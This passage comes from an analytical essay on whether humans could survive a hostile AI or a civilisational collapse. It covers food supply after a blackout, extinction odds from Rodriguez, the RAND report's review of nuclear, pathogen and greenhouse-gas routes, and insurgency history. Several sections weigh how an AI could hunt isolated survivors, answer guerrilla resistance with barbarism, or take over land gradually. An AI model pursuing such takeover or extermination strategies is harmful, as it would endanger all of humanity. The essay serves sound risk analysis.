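The number of people these harvests could feed depends on what happens to the food. Published estimates of everything edible that the world's farms grow, including grain that now goes to animals and biofuel, run from about 4,000 to 6,000 calories a day per person. Taking 5,000, and a ration of 2,100 calories a day:

people fed = 8 billion × (5,000 ÷ 2,100) × (1 − yield loss) × share of the harvest that people eat

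| Conditions | Yield loss | Share eaten | People fed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transport and rationing work, and few animals get grain | 40% | 80% | All 8 billion, with some to spare |
| Trade stops and much of the food spoils | 60% | 50% | 3.8 billion |
| Farmers lack seed and animals, and little food reaches the cities | 75% | 20% | About 1 billion |

The shares in the third column, which show how much of the harvest people eat, are guesses, and they affect the result more than the yields do. From the best case to the worst, the share falls by a factor of four and the harvest by a factor of 2.4. Harvests could also fall below the worst case if people fled the land or fought over it.

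Cities would have the most trouble feeding themselves. *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, a case study of a city of median size, found that gardens and public spaces could feed at most 20.4 per cent of residents, even with the best crops on every available plot. Feeding the rest would require fields outside the city, and fuel crops to run the tractors. Stored food would give people some time to adapt, but Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that the world's reserves would last only four to seven months.

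Some simple technology would survive. *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights* (JuanGarcia, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2025) lists recent work by the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a research group that also contributed to the yield estimates, including studies on generating electricity from car engines that run on gas from burning wood and on turning household ovens into wood stoves. However, it also reports that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia might directly destroy only 3 per cent of the world's industrial infrastructure but cut industrial output by 25 per cent as factories lost their suppliers.

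### The claim that a blackout would kill nine in ten Americans

The often-repeated claim that a year without electricity would kill up to 90 per cent of Americans comes from a 2008 congressional hearing on electromagnetic pulses, bursts of energy from high-altitude nuclear explosions that can damage electronics. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett cited a novel in which most Americans die after such an attack. William Graham, who chaired a commission on the subject, replied that nobody had experience of a country this size losing its infrastructure, but that about 30 million people, a tenth of the population, could probably survive in a basically rural economy. Later witnesses repeated the 90 per cent figure, sometimes as if the commission had calculated it.

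Thirty million is roughly the American population of 1860, but the land could feed more people than that. In 1900 the United States fed 76 million people and exported a great deal of grain, with hardly any tractors or synthetic fertiliser. But it had millions of working horses and a large farming population. It now lacks both, so Americans could not return to the farming of 1900 in a single season.

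Food stocks would probably not run out in the first year. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, calculates that American stores could feed the whole country for 21 to 22 months even in September, just before the main harvest. That assumes 2,100 calories a day per person, less waste, and no grain for livestock or biofuel. Richards was studying a disaster in which every crop dies but industry keeps working, so the country might also feed itself on bacteria grown on natural gas, using about 16 per cent of its annual gas production and 6 per cent of its electricity. In a blackout, people would still have the stored grain, but the factories needed to grow the bacteria would not be running.

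They would also have to move the food. Most of the stored calories are maize and soybeans, and much of that is in the Midwest, far from the big coastal cities. Feeding 340 million people 2,100 calories each a day in maize would take nearly 200,000 tonnes a day, or about 9,000 lorry loads. The country has enough heavy lorries, with millions in total, but somebody would have to find the diesel, pump it without mains power and protect the drivers. Clean water would be more urgent than food, because people can live for weeks without eating but only days without drinking.

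Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017 and left parts of the island without power for up to 11 months. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 extra deaths in the first six months, or about one in every 1,100 residents. But ships and aircraft brought in fuel, food and generators, which could not happen if the whole world had lost power. A year-long national blackout with no outside help could plausibly kill a large part of the population, though nobody has produced a calculation that supports a death toll of 90 per cent.

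Such a blackout is also partly preventable. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* estimates that protecting the American grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost roughly $20 billion, and protecting grids worldwide around $100 billion. Protection against cyberattacks, which AI would be more likely to use, would cost extra.

### From collapse to extinction

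Even under the worst of these estimates, far more people would survive than the species needs to continue. Luisa Rodriguez, in research for the Forethought Foundation, asked how likely it is that a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction within about a generation. She defines collapse as industrial food, water, power, transport and government all failing nearly everywhere for more than six months.

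She thinks extinction would be exceedingly unlikely if half the world died but buildings and climate were unharmed, very unlikely if 90 per cent died and the survivors also faced wrecked infrastructure and a nuclear winter, and fairly unlikely if 99.99 per cent died, leaving 800,000 people. She thinks it becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. Between 100 and 1,000 people might have enough genetic variety to repopulate the Earth.

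In Luisa Rodriguez's mildest case, a disaster kills half the population. She doubts that civilisation would then collapse, but if it did, she expects the survivors to hoard leftover supplies and fight over them. The remaining supplies would keep a smaller number of people alive for between a year and a decade. After that, she expects several tens of millions, about 1 per cent of those who lived through the original disaster, to survive indefinitely by farming, hunting and gathering. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* relates the difference between this outcome and extinction to the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that extinction would be far worse than the deaths of 99 per cent of people because it would also prevent all future generations.

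Surviving without infrastructure depends as much on knowing how to live in a place as on being tough. Rodriguez recalls the Franklin expedition, whose hundred or more well-equipped men died in the Arctic while Inuit hunters lived there as they had for centuries. Most office workers, like Franklin's crew, would not know how to survive. But she estimates that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers, who already know how to feed themselves from the land.

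Her main argument is that survivors would live in many separate groups, and all of them would have to fail. If n groups each have an independent chance q of dying out, then:

chance of extinction = qⁿ

If 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that every group dies out is about 1 in 3,000. If they survive in 80 groups of 100,000 with the same odds, the chance rises to 45 per cent, though Rodriguez finds it hard to believe that groups that large would nearly always die out.

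Assuming that the groups' fates are independent is reasonable for droughts and local epidemics but not for an enemy that is looking for survivors, since whatever finds one group may find the others. Such an enemy would also raise q, each group's chance of destruction. If q were 99.99 per cent for each of the 800 groups, the chance of extinction would rise from 1 in 3,000 to 92 per cent. Her estimates therefore apply much more to accidents, and to AI that destroys itself along with civilisation, than to AI that keeps operating and hunts people down. She also presents the work as a first step, and one section on how people would survive the early years is based on five to ten hours of research, mostly using popular books, newspaper articles and interviews.

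Geography would help some survivors. According to Live Science's *Nobody is preparing for the worst day in history*, a review of what makes countries resilient to global catastrophes found that Australia scores best, although even Australia would struggle without imported fuel, medicine and fertiliser.

### RAND's attempt to find an extinction scenario

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report published in May 2025, examines whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains in Scientific American that the team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove this hypothesis by looking at whether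 AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or deliberate changes to the climate.

They found no plausible way for AI to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. The nine nuclear powers have just over 12,000 warheads, too few to target everyone or to make all farmland radioactive. Even if AI aimed them at the places with the most to burn, the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

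The team found it harder to dismiss disease as an extinction threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. But the team thought that a combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone it reached. AI would then have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. By that stage, according to the team's report, the infrastructure on which AI now depends "would almost certainly shut down", so AI would need capable robots to kill the survivors. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

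The third scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries, and a few hundred million tonnes could make the whole planet uninhabitable. People make more plastic than that each year, but it is still an enormous amount to produce in secret. The report calls this a "true extinction threat", but says it is unclear what AI would contribute.

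The findings therefore did not fully support the hypothesis, although Vermeer's article stresses how hard extinction would be. The report also accepts that attacks combining several methods would be more dangerous. A disease would not have to kill nearly everyone if nuclear strikes then hit the places where survivors gathered. A small remaining population would also be more vulnerable to natural disasters.

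Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND's test is too strict, because conquerors seldom need to kill everybody. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led a country of 9 million to surrender, roughly one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. The example understates what the conquest took, because German troops had already overrun much of the Netherlands in four days of fighting and threatened to bomb Utrecht next. The government escaped to London and fought on from there, and Dutch people organised strikes and an underground resistance, but the country was not freed until Allied armies arrived. The example still supports the main point, that people could lose control of events while nearly all of them were alive, and would not decide what happened to them afterwards.

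### Whether people could fight back

Guerrillas have often beaten richer and better-equipped armies. *Rage Against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson, 2009) covers 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Great powers won 81 per cent of their wars against insurgents before the First World War, but only 40 per cent after it. Other states' success rate fell from 80 to 33 per cent. These figures count a draw as a failure for the state.

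Lyall and Wilson blame mechanization for armies' defeats by rebels. Nineteenth-century soldiers bought, demanded or stole their food locally, so they learned the language, the local feuds and whom to trust. An army with tanks and trucks brings its supplies from home and has much less contact with the population. It then cannot tell rebels from civilians, so it punishes the wrong people and drives them to join the rebels. Armies with more vehicles per soldier lost more often, even after allowing for other differences.

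An army of AI-controlled drones would have no soldiers among the local people, so on this theory it should be very bad at fighting guerrillas. But AI could use phones, cameras and intercepted messages to learn much of what those soldiers would have learned. People could escape some of this surveillance by giving up their devices, which is the kind of sacrifice the resilience objection says they can make. Osama bin Laden lived for years in a Pakistani town without a telephone or internet connection, and the United States found him by tracking a courier. Large groups would find it harder to hide, because they need fields and fires that a drone can see.

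The theory is disputed. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines?*, found no relationship between how mechanised armies were and how many civilians died in conflicts from 1989 to 2016, although the theory implies one. Ryan Van Wie and Jacob Walden compared American and British units in Iraq and concluded that how an army uses its vehicles matters as well as how many it has.

Insurgents also do better with help from abroad, as Lyall and Wilson found. The Soviet Union and China armed North Vietnam, and the United States armed the Afghans who fought the Soviet army. People who resisted AI in one country could hope for similar help from other countries, unless AI controlled those too.

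In *How the Weak Win Wars*, the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft looked at about 200 wars since 1800 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other, measured by population and armed forces. The stronger side won 71.5 per cent of them, but its share of wins fell from 88 per cent in the first half of the nineteenth century to just under 49 per cent in the second half of the twentieth.

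He argues that the combination of the two sides' strategies decides these wars. A strategy is direct if it aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and indirect if it aims to destroy the enemy's will to fight. According to a summary of the book by the French Ministry of Defence (2013), the stronger side won 76.8 per cent of wars in which both sides took the same approach, but only 36.4 per cent of those in which they took opposite ones. The second figure comes from just 22 wars, of which the stronger side won eight. In a typical war of opposite approaches, a conventional army seeks battle with guerrillas who avoid it. The war drags on, and the stronger side eventually withdraws because its survival was never at stake.

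This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a strong attacker can also fight indirectly. In Arreguín-Toft's scheme, it does so through barbarism, the deliberate harming of civilians and prisoners. An attacker that answers guerrilla war with barbarism is using the same approach as its opponent, and strong sides usually win such wars. AI with no qualms about killing and no voters to answer to would have little reason to choose a direct attack, which tends to fail against guerrillas.

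### The emus and the limits of the comparison

In a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski argued that people, with all their intelligence and technology, can still fail against much less intelligent animals. His example was Australia's attempt in late 1932 to use soldiers with machine guns against about 20,000 emus that were eating wheat in the west of the country. The birds scattered into small groups and ran out of range.

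The army sent only Major G. P. W. Meredith and two soldiers against the emus, with two machine guns and 10,000 rounds. He reported killing 986 birds, about 5 per cent of the total, with 9,860 rounds before the government recalled him. The government later paid hunters for each bird instead, and they claimed 57,034 bounties in six months of 1934. Emus survived on the mainland because they had a continent to live in and nobody needed to kill them all. Hunters and settlers without machine guns had wiped them out on Tasmania, King Island and Kangaroo Island by the second half of the nineteenth century.

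Human insurgents have usually benefited from similar restraint. The states they fought mostly wanted to govern them, tax them or install a friendly government, so they needed the population alive. The United States could have destroyed North Vietnam with nuclear weapons and chose not to. Where a stronger side did set out to destroy a people, living without modern infrastructure gave little protection. In 1904 German troops drove the Herero, cattle herders in what is now Namibia, into a desert and guarded the waterholes. Between half and four-fifths of the Herero died there or in the camps that followed. Lyall and Wilson acknowledge that their data probably miss some nineteenth-century insurgencies because the state destroyed the whole society. Those cases would be the most useful evidence about extermination.

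How far the record of insurgency applies therefore depends on whether AI needs human workers. If it needs electricians and miners, it has to govern them, and it would face the same difficulties as the French in Algeria or the Americans in Vietnam. Those workers could also sabotage the machines it runs on. If robots have replaced them, AI does not need anyone's cooperation, and the emus of Tasmania, which settlers hunted to extinction, are a closer comparison than the emus that escaped Major Meredith's soldiers in Western Australia in 1932.

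People who tried to defeat AI by cutting off its power would have to decide how much of their own power to give up. If the middle or lower estimates of how many people could be fed are right, a worldwide grid shutdown could starve billions, so few governments would order one and the threat might not be credible. Disconnecting only the data centres would kill far fewer people. That option becomes more dangerous as AI comes to manage water, power and food supplies, because disconnecting them would then cause many of the same failures as shutting down the grid.

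### Attacks that do not depend on infrastructure

A disease can kill people without damaging power stations, and AI cannot catch it. People's ability to heal and reproduce, which the objection counts as their great advantage, does not protect them if the disease kills them first. The best defence is isolation, which can work extremely well. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa kept ships away and the territory had no deaths from the influenza pandemic, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. But American Samoa had warning of the pandemic, and nobody was deliberately trying to spread the virus there. The danger also grows as AI comes to rely less on human workers.

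AI could also take over land and resources gradually. People can give up electricity, but they cannot give up food, and the less technology they have, the more land they need to produce it:

| How people get food | Land per person |
| --- | --- |
| Industrial potato fields near a city | 156 square metres |
| Farming in about 1800 | about 4,000 square metres of cropland, plus pasture |
| Hunting and gathering before farming | 13 square kilometres or more |

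*Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade* provides the first figure, which assumes that people eat nothing but potatoes. The other two are cropland in 1800 and the world's ice-free land before farming, each divided by the number of people alive at the time. A group that abandoned modern farming to avoid depending on the grid would need about 25 times as much cropland as one that kept it, and a group that went back to hunting would need tens of thousands of times as much land. Because they need so much land, the groups best protected from a blackout would also be the most vulnerable to losing territory.

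The Lakota of the American plains lived largely without industry and were formidable fighters. With their Cheyenne and Arapaho allies, they beat the US cavalry at the Little Bighorn in 1876. But they depended on bison, which had numbered in the tens of millions at the start of the century. By 1889 only about a thousand were left. Some army officers welcomed the slaughter, but most of the hunters just wanted hides, which tanneries turned into leather goods and drive belts for factory machines. Without the herds, the Lakota had to live on government rations.
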